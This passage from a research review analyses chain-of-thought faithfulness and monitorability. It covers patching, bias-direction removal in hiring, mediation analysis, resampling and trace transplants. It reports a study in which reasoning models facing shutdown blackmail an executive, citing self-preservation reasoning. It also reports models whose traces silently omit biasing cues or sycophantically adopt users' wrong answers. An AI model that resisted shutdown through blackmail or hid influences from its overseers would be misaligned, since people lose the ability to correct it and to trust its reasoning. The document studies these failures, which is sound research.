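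The comparison with random heads matters because patching can restore the uncued answer without showing anything about the cue's path. Replacing the entire residual stream after the last layer, for example, would do so every time. The result here is informative because the patch needs so few heads and fails with random ones.

Some of the important heads attend mainly to the letter of the cued option. Gupta and colleagues call these heads readers, and they call heads writers if they reverse many flips but usually attend elsewhere. The evidence that readers pick up the cue and pass it to writers is weaker. The researchers tested this connection only in Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the effect of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. A head may also attend to a letter because the model is already about to choose it.

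Gupta and colleagues also tested whether attention patterns control how strongly a model follows a cue. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the final stage of reinforcement learning made suggested answers more influential. They ran the versions from before and after this stage with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers. This moved the cue's effect between 61% and 73% of the way to the other version's level. In Tulu, swapping some random sets of layers moved the effect just as far, but those sets included a layer with an important writer. Sets that avoided the relevant layers all moved the effect by less than 30%.

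In all these tests, the models answered without writing a trace. Patching is harder after a trace because the cued and uncued runs soon contain different words, so tokens at the same position no longer correspond. Researchers can either patch only within the prompt or give both runs the same trace. It is unclear whether the same eight heads would matter after a thousand tokens of reasoning. Their role in sycophancy was already modest when the models gave free-form answers instead of choosing from listed options.

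*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* reports that seven analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism for an authority cue in models that reason before answering. The analyses included patching, a search for directions in the residual stream, and a sweep over tokens and layers. The paper notes that such a mechanism may still exist. One possible explanation is that the cue makes small changes to many sentences in the trace, in which case no small set of heads or tokens would carry most of its effect.

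### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Investigators can also try to remove a cue's information throughout the network without identifying its path. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for race and gender in hiring decisions. They gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in the candidate's implied race or gender, usually signaled by the name. The name is the cue, and the bias is the difference in interview rates between the two groups.

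The four open-weight models had racial biases of less than 2% when given simple prompts with an instruction not to discriminate. Adding realistic details about the employer, such as Meta's location and culture, raised the bias to as much as 11% (in Mistral Small 24B). Every significant bias favoured Black over White candidates or women over men.

For race, Karvonen and Marks used the difference between the two groups' average activations in a separate, synthetic dataset, rescaled to a direction u of length 1. They then calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u, and replaced every activation v with

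v − ((v·u) − b)u.

If one group's activations average 3 along u and the other's average 1, the edit sets every activation's component along u to the midpoint, 2. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit for race and gender at every token and layer. Setting the component to zero, as in the necessity check described earlier, badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, while setting it to the midpoint was less disruptive.

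After the edit, the bias was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. The models' overall acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%, and their MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, so the edit did not reduce the bias simply by breaking the models. The edit also reduced the bias when the résumés had no names but mentioned membership of an alumni group at a historically Black or a predominantly White college. Because the directions came from a dataset without these college affiliations, this result suggests that they represent something closer to race than to particular names.

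The traces that omitted race and gender came from different models than the ones in which the directions were removed. Karvonen and Marks searched the written justifications of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in settings where the decisions were biased, and found no mention of either attribute. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's implied race or gender had changed the decision, and none of the traces acknowledged this influence. The results therefore show unstated influence in one set of models and successful removal in another, but they don't show whether removing the directions would have changed the decisions in the first set.

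A small difference in interview rates can also hide influence on individual decisions. If five résumés in a hundred got an interview only with a Black candidate's name and another five only with a White candidate's name, the measured bias would be zero, even though changing the name would change the decision in ten cases. To check whether the edit removes this influence too, researchers would need to count the decisions that still change when only the name does.

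## Splitting the cue's effect into direct and text-carried parts

Comparing a model's answers with and without a cue gives the cue's total effect. To measure how much of it passes through the written trace, an investigator can take the trace the model wrote for one prompt, append it to the other prompt, and see which answer the model is then most likely to give. This is a form of causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics and epidemiology for dividing an effect between the routes it takes.

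*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates the method with people who stop smoking. Stopping may affect their risk of a heart attack partly by changing their blood pressure and partly in other ways. In 1992, Robins and Greenland defined the effect through those other ways as the effect stopping would have if each person's blood pressure stayed what it would have been had they kept smoking. Judea Pearl later named this the natural direct effect.

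*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) warns that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if it is clear how to carry out the intervention in practice. An investigator cannot carry out this intervention on a person, but can do so on a language model by pasting the uncued trace after the cued prompt.

### Four combinations of prompt and trace

Let x₀ be the uncued prompt and x₁ the cued one, and let c₀ and c₁ be the traces the model writes under each. In the invented case, suppose the average probability of B, the option the professor favoured, is as follows:

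| | Trace written without the cue (c₀) | Trace written with the cue (c₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the cue (x₀) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Prompt with the cue (x₁) | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Writing p(x, c) for the probability of B after prompt x and trace c, the effects are

total effect = p(x₁, c₁) − p(x₀, c₀) = 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35

direct effect = p(x₁, c₀) − p(x₀, c₀) = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10

indirect effect = p(x₀, c₁) − p(x₀, c₀) = 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

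The values in the table are averages over many traces. After a single finished trace, the model is usually close to certain of its answer, so 0.40 may mean that about 40% of the cued traces lead it to B. With 100 traces per prompt, the table takes 400 short runs in which the model only gives an answer.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.30, and the remaining 0.05 of the total effect is an interaction. The cued prompt raises the probability of B by 0.10 after an uncued trace but by 0.15 after a cued one, perhaps because the professor's remark makes the model more likely to accept a weak argument for B. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) accounts for such interactions with the rule that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change removes the cue from the prompt but keeps the cued trace, so its direct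 effect is 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15 and the total effect is 0.20 − (−0.15) = 0.35. An investigator could therefore report that the text carries 57% of the effect (0.20/0.35), or 71% (0.25/0.35) if they assign the interaction to the text.

The mismatch between the total effect and the sum of its parts can be much larger. If a model chooses B only when both the prompt and the trace are cued, the total effect is 1 and both parts are 0. If either is enough on its own, both parts are 1 and the total is still 1. The interaction also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the invented case has a total effect of 1.59, a direct effect of 0.54 and an indirect effect of 0.98, so the interaction shrinks from 14% of the total to 4%. Activation patching has a similar problem because it estimates an indirect effect for each component of the network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues,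 2026) describes interactions hidden in those estimates.

The direct effect includes every route except the words of the trace. When the investigator pastes c₁ after the uncued prompt, the network recomputes all its activations from the new text. This removes any information about the professor that the activations at the trace's tokens carried but the words did not express. The influence of that information therefore counts as direct, even though it originally passed through the trace's tokens. Blocking the answer's attention to the question leaves that route open, so swapping traces gives the more useful split for monitoring.

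Researchers treated the reasoning trace as a mediator before they applied the idea to cues. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) changed the reasoning problem and took a high direct effect to mean that the model relied more on the problem than on its reasoning steps. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a model's answer should depend on the problem. A direct effect is more worrying when the only change to the prompt is a professor's unsupported opinion.

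### Direct and indirect effects of undisclosed cues

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava used mediation analysis to test whether undisclosed cues affect the answer through the trace. They started from runs in which the cue changed the answer but their judge model detected no disclosure of it in the trace. Three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B) answered school science questions from ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA, and yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that require several facts. The 2026 revision added Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA.

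One cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, and another was a metadata tag that gave the answer. For the third, the prompt contained four solved examples with a black square beside each correct option, and the question had a black square beside the cued option.

Zaman and Srivastava calculated confidence intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from their cases with repeats allowed, and adjusted the intervals for bias and skew. The intervals show how much the averages might vary with different questions. They don't cover variation between traces for the same question, because greedy decoding gives only one trace per prompt.

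With the professor cue, the 95% interval for the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. For Gemma, the direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, while for Llama-3-8B the indirect effect was larger on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. The paper plots these effects but doesn't list their values.

The direct effect was generally larger for metadata cues, while the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the tag reveals the answer outright, which encourages the model to rationalise it, whereas the model has to work with the squares more implicitly as it reasons. This is plausible, but the cues also differ in strength. On ARC-Easy, Gemma made 2,272 undisclosed switches to the cued option with the metadata tag and only 69 with the squares. If 50 switches in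 each group happened by chance, they would make up 2% of the metadata cases and 72% of the black-square cases.

Chance switches can look like indirect effects. Suppose the added text changes the greedy trace, and the new trace happens to contain an argument for the cued option. That trace will favour the cued option even after the uncued prompt, so the analysis will find a large indirect effect and no direct effect, although the content of the cue did nothing. This error is especially likely on StrategyQA, where questions have only two options and every chance switch therefore lands on the cued answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin's results suggest that chance explains little of the effect for strong cues. For weak cues, its contribution could be measured with a placebo cue, or by fixing the cued option in advance and sampling many traces for every question, including those where the answer did not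 change.

Qwen-3-32B had negative indirect effects under the metadata cue, meaning that when both traces followed the uncued prompt, the one written under the cue made the cued option less likely than the uncued one did. In the invented case, p(x₀, c₁) might fall to, say, 0.15 while the full cued run still reached 0.55. The trace may have continued to support the model's original answer, and the model then followed the tag anyway. A monitor that didn't know about the tag might still catch this kind of influence by noticing that the answer does not follow from the reasoning. The drops are probably small because the analysis includes only questions on which the uncued model preferred another option, so the cued option had little probability to lose.

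Zaman and Srivastava also added up the probabilities of all the uncued options, and found more cases where the indirect effect exceeded the direct effect. They conclude that cued traces can work by suppressing alternatives as well as by promoting the cued option. But if the listed options took up all the probability, any gain for the cued option would be an equal loss for the others, and the two analyses would give the same result. They can differ only because some probability falls on other tokens, so part of the apparent suppression could come from the model becoming less likely to name any option at that point.

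### What the swapped trace carries

Many of the traces in these experiments contain the answer as well as the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava give the example of a StrategyQA question about whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without the cue, the model wrote that mercury has a very low viscosity, then that its high viscosity would resist the coin, and concluded "No". With the professor cue, it again wrote that mercury has a very low viscosity, but claimed that the flowing metal would pull the coin along, and concluded "Yes". Neither trace mentions that the coin would float because mercury is denser than an ordinary coin.

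When the cued trace follows the uncued prompt, the trace ends with "So, the answer is: A) Yes" just before the model answers. The model may copy that conclusion. The indirect effect then measures how reliably the model copies a stated answer, and it would be positive whether or not the argument about flowing mercury had any influence.

This weakens Zaman and Srivastava's inference that the traces are not purely post-hoc. A model could settle on "Yes" when it reads the professor's opinion, then write a justification that ends with that answer. The justification would be entirely post-hoc in the ordinary sense, yet its last line would still carry the choice into the final answer. To test the effect of the argument alone, the investigator could delete the stated conclusion from every trace before swapping them. Cutting traces at several points would also help. Macar and colleagues use partial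 transplants of this kind to distinguish a sudden change from a bias that builds up without being stated.

The researchers keep only undisclosed traces, so they exclude those that mention the cue openly, such as "the professor suggests B, so I choose B". This is the right restriction for asking whether *silent* traces carry influence, but the result no longer describes the cue's effect in general. The judge also made errors, and about 13% of the traces it marked as undisclosed did disclose the cue. If those traces had an indirect effect of 0.6 and silent ones had none, the average would still be about 0.08. The stricter check, on traces with no words from the cue, did not cover the mediation analysis.

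Many of Llama-3-8B's cued traces were empty or contained only repeated end-of-text tokens. On two question sets, so few usable traces remained under the black-square cue that Zaman and Srivastava left the model out. An empty trace can't contain an argument for the cued option, so in those runs the cue must have acted directly. Excluding those runs overstates how much of the cue's effect the text carried.

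### Traces the model might not have written

Mediation analysis assumes that the model uses a swapped trace as it would use one it wrote under the current prompt. In the table, p(x₀, c₁) is the model's response to reasoning it wrote under a different prompt, which it might rarely or never write under this one. If the model detects the mismatch, it may rely on the trace less than usual.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, show that this can happen after a small edit. They had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step, and changed a digit in one of the written steps. On average, the model's next number was consistent with the edited digit only 39.3% of the time. In a hand-labelled sample of 60 free continuations, 73% explicitly identified and corrected the error.

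The researchers then made the same change inside the network instead of in the text. For one of the addition steps, the edit took effect most often in the middle layers, from 5 to 19. They suggest that the early layers check the reasoning for inconsistencies and that the model then finds another route to the answer. If so, a step might contribute to the answer in an ordinary run but appear irrelevant when edited.

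A swapped trace is less conspicuous than a wrong digit because it is a complete text that the same model wrote about the same question. Restricting the analysis to undisclosed traces also helps, since a trace that refers to a professor would look strange after a prompt that mentions none. If the model still relies less on a trace because it was swapped in, the estimated indirect effect would probably be too small, and the direct effect could be too large or too small. Investigators could look for mismatches by comparing the probability of each token in the trace under the two prompts and finding where the swap makes the text much less likely.

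In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) block attention instead of swapping traces. They compare the model's answer probabilities with and without attention from the answer tokens to the prompt. This measures direct reliance on the whole prompt and needs no planted cue. A companion measure blocks attention to the trace instead. The researchers tested both measures on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B disclosed the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so the researchers expected Qwen to depend more on its trace.

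Blocking the trace gave the opposite ranking. Gradient-based measures, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt or the trace, ranked the models as expected. Ranking two models is a weak test, because an uninformative measure would get the order right half the time. The test also assumes that a model that discloses more cues depends more on its trace, which Zaman and Srivastava's results give reason to doubt. Jia and colleagues also found that the prompt-blocking measure becomes unreliable when the model is nearly certain of its answer, as it often is when the trace already contains an answer.

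### Whether more samples reveal the cue

Zaman and Srivastava attribute many omissions to compression, which makes a trace incomplete but not unfaithful. To test this they introduced faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k traces discloses the cue. If n sampled traces for a question end in the cued answer and d of them disclose the cue,

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They drew 128 samples per question, left out questions with fewer than 16 cued answers, and calculated the measure for k from 1 to 16. They reasoned that it should rise with k if the omissions are partly incompleteness, and stay flat if the traces are genuinely unfaithful.

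With the professor cue, Gemma's average rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, which is where the 90% disclosure figure mentioned earlier comes from. The two Llama models rose more slowly and stayed below 0.5. With metadata tags and black squares, extra samples made little difference.

This experiment increases the "budget" by adding traces, without making any trace longer. Suppose 40 traces give the cued answer and 5 of them disclose the cue. Then faithful@1 is 5/40, or 0.125, while faithful@16 is 0.94. Any model that occasionally discloses a cue will show this increase, because a larger sample is more likely to include a disclosure. If every question had the same disclosure rate, a 13% rate would be enough to produce Gemma's 0.9, and a 4% rate would produce 0.5. Someone who reads one trace, as users and monitors normally do, would still miss the cue in most cases.

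A rising curve shows that the model sometimes discloses the cue, but not that lack of space caused the omissions. A sentence such as "the professor suggested B" takes only a few tokens, and brevity did not explain the omissions in Chen and colleagues' tests. Compression also doesn't explain why Gemma sometimes mentions a professor but almost never a metadata tag, which is just as easy to put into words. A direct test would ask the same model for longer traces and count how many disclose the cue. Zaman and Srivastava considered this but rejected it because models may stop early, and forcing them to continue may produce unnatural text.

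### Incomplete or unfaithful

The final version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* claims only that the absence of cue words alone does not prove that a trace is unfaithful. A trace that changes the model's answer is at least part of how the model reached that answer, so the mediation results support this claim, with the reservations above about stated answers and chance switches.

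Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a higher standard. They agree that a faithful trace need not report every internal computation, and they cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that tests of disclosure can overstate unfaithfulness. But they consider a trace unfaithful if it omits any *critical* cause of the answer. They describe traces that leave out a memorised shortcut as "lossy, not false", and potentially useful once someone has validated them. When a biasing cue drives the answer, they call the trace "actively misleading" because it misrepresents the decision process.

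Much of the disagreement is about what "complete" means. Jia and colleagues call a trace complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the trace is known. Suppose the professor's remark led the model to write a slanted argument for B but had no direct effect on the answer. The trace would be complete by their definition, and also necessary, since changing it would change the answer. Barez and colleagues would count it as incomplete, and therefore unfaithful, because it never mentions the professor. Mediation analysis can establish the first kind of completeness but gives no evidence about the second.

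For cases selected because the cue changed the answer, the stricter standard seems better, since a cue whose removal would reverse the conclusion is hardly a minor detail lost in compression. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that, in practice, a trace is detailed enough if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction, though they acknowledge that it may still omit the cue. The coin example passes that test, since anyone who reads the cued trace will expect the answer "Yes". But the same reader would also expect "Yes" if the professor had said nothing, and in that case the model answered "No".

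## Resampling the reasoning to find where the cue acts

Swapping whole traces between prompts shows how much of a cue's effect passes through the text, but not where in the text the effect arises. The professor's remark might shape the opening sentence, a step in the middle or the conclusion. An investigator can locate the effect by cutting a trace at a chosen point, letting the model write the rest many times, and counting how often it gives each answer. The investigator then repeats this with one more sentence of the trace included. Any difference between the two counts beyond sampling error comes from the added sentence.

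### How much one sentence matters

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, define the importance of a sentence Sᵢ in four steps:

1. Keep everything before Sᵢ and let the model write the rest 100 times. Each run has a new sentence, Tᵢ, in place of Sᵢ.
2. Do the same with Sᵢ left in.
3. From the first set, keep only the runs in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ. A separate model turns sentences into vectors, and two sentences count as different if their vectors are less similar than the median pair's.
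4. Compare the two sets of answers.

The third step matters because the model often makes the same point in other words, and such runs reveal little about what the sentence contributes. The importance is

importance(Sᵢ) = D[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ],

where A′ is the answer without the sentence, A is the answer with it, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

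D[p ‖ q] = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), summed over the possible answers a.

Suppose 60% of the runs with a sentence end in B and 40% in A. When a different sentence takes its place, 30% end in B and 70% in A. The original sentence's importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4), or about 0.18. A sentence that lowered the share of B answers from 60% to 30% would score about 0.19, so the measure doesn't show which way the answers moved. For a cue that points to B, the plain difference in the share of B answers is more useful.

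Bogdan and colleagues applied the measure to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on ten maths problems it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered more than calculations. An older method, which interrupts the trace and makes the model answer immediately, ranked calculations highest. It can miss the importance of a plan because a model that has to answer before doing the calculations cannot benefit from having planned them.

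These problems contained no cue, and a sentence's importance alone does not show a cue's influence, because the model might have written the same sentence without the professor's remark. The investigator needs evidence both that the cue affected the sentence and that the sentence affected the answer.

### Ideas that come back

Replacing a sentence may change little because the same content reappears a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's *resilience*, the number of times they have to intervene before its content stops reappearing. They resample from the sentence's position and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there, repeating this until no close match appears.

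A second measure, importance++, uses only runs in which the content never returns:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

They tested both on a fictional scenario in which a model learns that it is about to be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. They used 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four interventions, and their importance++ was only 0.001 to 0.003. The simpler measure gave similar scores to every type of sentence, while importance++ was higher for sentences that formed a plan. A reason that appears in a trace may therefore have little effect on the decision.

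Importance++ can overstate an argument's importance because it selects runs by what happens after the intervention. If a model settles on A early, it has no reason to repeat an argument for B, so the runs without that argument will include many that end in A for other reasons.

Macar and colleagues did not measure resilience on cued questions, where it could be informative. If an argument for B kept returning when the prompt included the professor's remark but disappeared quickly when the remark was left out, the remark would probably be causing the argument to return.

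### Replacements the model could have written

Resampling also produces on-policy text, which the model could plausibly have written at that point. Earlier studies often inserted handwritten sentences instead. Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches on the blackmail traces by adding sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. The off-policy sentences were written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

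Off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the blackmail rate, while some types of on-policy sentence eliminated blackmail entirely. The model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 11% of the on-policy insertions and 25% to 28% of the off-policy ones. On-policy sentences may have more effect partly because a sentence sampled for a particular point in the reasoning can raise a doubt about the plan under discussion, whereas a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" doesn't address any specific part of the plan.

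The advantage is also not universal. On maths problems, the model ignored 32% of the resampled sentences and only 9% of the handwritten ones, although the resampled sentences had a slightly larger average effect on the surrounding text. If inserting a sentence changes nothing, its content may therefore still matter, especially where the model is weighing up a decision.

### Moving a cued trace to the uncued prompt

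Macar and colleagues' transplant experiment connects these methods to cues. It uses the 40 MMLU questions and hand-picked undisclosed traces described earlier. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, and the cue was a professor's endorsement of a wrong option. The researchers took these steps for every sentence in each trace:

1. Cut the trace after that sentence.
2. Place the part before the cut after the uncued prompt, as if the model had started its reasoning that way.
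3. Let the model continue 100 times and record the share of cued answers.

Each trace yields a curve that starts near the rate at which the model gives the cued answer without the cue. Each later point shows how often a model that has never seen the professor's remark gives that answer when it continues from the text so far. The curve would jump if the cue acted at a single step, and would stay flat if the cue acted only after the reasoning, by overriding it when the model answers.

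Most of the curves rose gradually. Macar and colleagues describe the cue's effects as subtle, diffuse and cumulative, and write in their slides for a 2026 conference that there is "no single pivot point". In their account, a model makes many small choices as it reasons, such as which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to go back over a step. The cue slightly biases each choice, and the bias accumulates. They call this "nudged reasoning", and consider that a better description than saying the model invents a justification for an answer it has already chosen.

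They also found that the word "Wait", which these models often write before reconsidering, appeared 30% less often with the cue. This supports the idea that the cue makes the models less likely to reconsider. The comparison covers all their traces, not only the hand-picked ones, so it avoids the selection problem discussed below. The result would be more convincing as a rate per thousand words, since shorter traces would contain fewer uses of "Wait" anyway.

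Their other argument is that more than 80% of cues left the answer unchanged in earlier tests. A weak effect on every question would explain that, but so would a cue that decides the answer on a few questions and has no effect on the rest.

A transplanted trace is not strictly on-policy, because the model wrote it with the cue present. Suppose the cue makes each of 30 sentences 10% more likely. Each sentence would still look plausible after the uncued prompt, but the whole sequence would be about 17 times less likely than with the cue (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17). In practice, the model still seems to follow these traces, since by the last sentence nearly all of its continuations gave the cued answer.

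### Why the curve would rise without a cue

The researchers transplanted only traces that ended in the cued answer. Any trace that ends in B will contain more and more support for B as it goes on, whatever led to that answer, and its last sentences may state the answer outright, so some rise is inevitable.

We can calculate how large it would be. Let pᵢ be the chance that the uncued model ends in B after the first i sentences of a trace, and let p₀ be the chance at the start. If the traces come from the uncued model and nobody selects among them, the average of pᵢ stays at p₀ throughout, because cutting a trace and continuing it just produces another ordinary uncued trace. Among the traces that end in B, however, the average is

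p₀ + Var(pᵢ)/p₀,

where Var is the variance of pᵢ across all the traces. It is zero at the start, when the traces are identical, and grows as they diverge. By the end, each trace leads either to B or to something else, so the variance is p₀(1 − p₀) and the selected average is 1.

Suppose p₀ = 0.20 and, halfway through, half the traces have a 35% chance of ending in B and the other half have a 5% chance. The overall average is still 20%. But seven-eighths of the traces that end in B come from the 35% group, so the average chance among them is already about 31%. Their curve has risen by 11 points at the halfway mark and will reach 100% by the end, with no cue involved.

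The real curves have the same endpoints. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a 2026 replication, reports that the average share of cued answers on 28 of the questions rose from 0.30 to 0.99. Uncued traces chosen because they end in the same wrong answer would also go from 0.30 to about 1. A question was included if the cue added at least 10 points, but the curve rose by 69. Its height is therefore almost useless for measuring the strength of the cue.

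A gradual rise is not specific to cues, either. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gave one model's partial traces to another and found that longer portions generally helped more. The shape of the rise depended on the task and on whether the second model could continue reasoning. When it had to answer immediately, accuracy on competition maths and logic puzzles stayed low until late in the trace. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that when a trace is already flawed, a regenerated last quarter typically continues the same mistaken reasoning, though it sometimes reaches a different wrong answer.

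The transplant does show that the text alone can lead the uncued model to the cued answer. This is evidence against one possibility that Macar and colleagues set out to test, that cued traces contain reasoning so illogical that an uncued model would reject it. The transplant doesn't show that the cue caused the persuasive sentences, or that the cue affected many of them.

### The missing control

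A suitable control would transplant *uncued* traces that reach the same wrong answer on the same questions. Both groups would then have been chosen for the same ending, so a difference between their curves would need another explanation:

| Cued curve compared with the control | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Higher near the start | The cue slants the opening of the trace |
| Lower until near the end | With the cue, the model reaches B from text that would ordinarily lead elsewhere |
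| About the same | The cue makes ordinary B traces more common without changing what they contain |

The last outcome would be the strongest evidence against the nudging account as a description of individual traces, though the cue would still have influenced which kind of trace the model wrote. The data for the control probably already exist. Macar and colleagues drew 100 uncued answers for every question, and about 30% of these chose the cued option on average, so most questions should supply several suitable traces. Their paper's appendices don't include this comparison. The only control for selection there is for the blackmail study, where they repeated the sentence insertions at random positions.

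The replication comes closer. It gave the 14-billion-parameter model's traces to two smaller models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has the same teacher model as the larger model, while Qwen3-1.7B has a different training history. The replication then repeated the experiment with uncued traces that reached the *correct* answer.

| Receiving model | Transplanted trace | Answer counted | Share at the start | Share at the end |
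|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | Cued, wrong | Cued | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | Uncued, correct | Correct | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Cued, wrong | Cued | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Uncued, correct | Correct | 0.36 | 0.84 |

Traces written without a cue moved the smaller models about as far as the cued traces did, as we would expect if the rise mainly reflects the answer a trace is heading toward. This comparison is not an exact control, because correct reasoning may move a model in ways that wrong reasoning cannot, and because nobody ran it on the 14-billion-parameter model.

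On seven of the 35 questions common to both conditions, Qwen3-1.7B almost always followed the correct trace but followed the cued one only about 15% of the time. On six others it did the reverse. The replication attributes this to the model's prior preferences, not to any ability to detect biased reasoning. Qwen3's unaided answers fit that explanation. It almost never chose the cued answer in the first group (1%) and rarely chose the correct one in the second (5%). On the 18 questions where it followed both traces, it gave each answer at least a third of the time unaided. A second model may therefore reject a cued trace because it already favoured another answer.

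The replication also found that the 47 entries in the original question set contained only 38 different questions. The duplicates had identical transplants, so they add no evidence, and the spread of the published curves is based on somewhat fewer questions than it appears to be.

### Averaging over every cued trace

The investigator can avoid the selection problem by transplanting all the cued traces, or a random sample of them, whatever answer they reached. The average at the last sentence is then the chance of B given the uncued prompt and a cued trace. Subtracting the uncued rate from this average gives the indirect effect from the mediation analysis.

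In the invented case, the indirect effect was 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. Suppose the 55% of cued traces that ended in B led the uncued model to answer B 70% of the time, while the rest did so only 3% of the time. The overall average is 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.03, or about 0.40. An investigator who transplanted only the traces ending in B would measure a rise of 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, two and a half times the indirect effect.

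The curve for all the cued traces can also show where the cue's influence shifts from the prompt to the text already written. If the professor's remark stays in the prompt, the average chance of B is 0.55 at every point, because continuing a cued trace under the cued prompt produces another cued trace. The gap in the average chance of B between the two prompts changes as the trace gets longer. Of the figures below, only the halfway one is new.

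| Portion of the cued trace supplied | Cue in the prompt | Cue removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Half | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| All | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The first gap is the total effect. The last is the part that remains when the model has the whole cued trace but not the cue. Between them, the gap shrinks wherever the text starts to carry influence that would otherwise have required the professor's remark. In this example, it shrinks by 12 points over the first half of the trace and 8 over the second. A sharp drop at one stage would suggest that the cue mainly acts there, whereas a steady decline would be evidence for cumulative nudging.

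Removing traces that disclose the cue reintroduces some selection, so it would be wise to plot the curve with and without them. Traces also differ in length, and averaging at the same percentage of each trace can turn sudden changes at different points into a smooth slope. The individual curves are still needed to tell sudden changes from gradual ones.

### Small shifts in decisions about résumés

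Macar and colleagues' hiring experiment is closer to this design because they did not select traces by their answers. They used Karvonen and Marks's résumé prompts and asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview the candidate for a mid-level IT job. They chose eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, with yes answers averaging 46%, and generated 500 traces for each résumé under each of four names.

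Instead of resampling one trace heavily, they continued each trace once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences, after replacing names and pronouns with neutral words, and calculated the effect of each group C:

Effect(C) = average over sentences sᵢ in C of [p(yes | first i sentences) − p(yes | first i − 1 sentences)].

The one type of sentence with a consistent effect was variants of "But the question is whether to interview". These raised the chance of a yes on all eight résumés, by 1 to 7.5 points, presumably because an interview is a smaller commitment than a job. Mentioning that one candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance by about 6 points.

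Other effects are less clear. The paper reports that describing a candidate as overqualified strongly encouraged a no. But its detailed results list "So maybe he's overqualified" among the sentences that most favoured a yes on four of the eight résumés, by 1.0 to 1.3 points. Noise could explain effects this small, since with one continuation per position, the average for a group of 1,000 sentences has a standard error of up to about 2 points. The wording may also matter, because "maybe" allows the reasoning to go on to answer the objection.

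To connect the sentences to the cue, the researchers compared traces about Black women with traces about White men, the pair with the largest difference in decisions. Sentences more common for one group tended to have effects in the direction of the overall bias, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.25). A separate regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the bias to which sentences appeared in the trace, and the result was significant for five of the eight résumés.

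That percentage probably overestimates how much the sentences caused. The regression does not use resampling, so a sentence that merely announces the decision gets credit for it. Macar and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a no 99% of the time, yet adding it changes almost nothing because the earlier text has already settled the answer. The resampled effects are better evidence. They support the idea that a name changes which considerations the model writes down, and that each consideration then changes the decision slightly.

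### Sentences that commit a model to the user's answer

Sudden commitment seems common in a related setting. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for single sentences that commit a model to a user's wrong suggestion. The model answered science questions from ARC after a five-turn conversation in which the user expressed uncertainty or described a personal stake. Duszenko kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly without this pressure.

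For each sentence, Duszenko generated 20 continuations from just before it and 20 from just after:

Imp(sₖ) = share correct before sₖ − share correct after sₖ.

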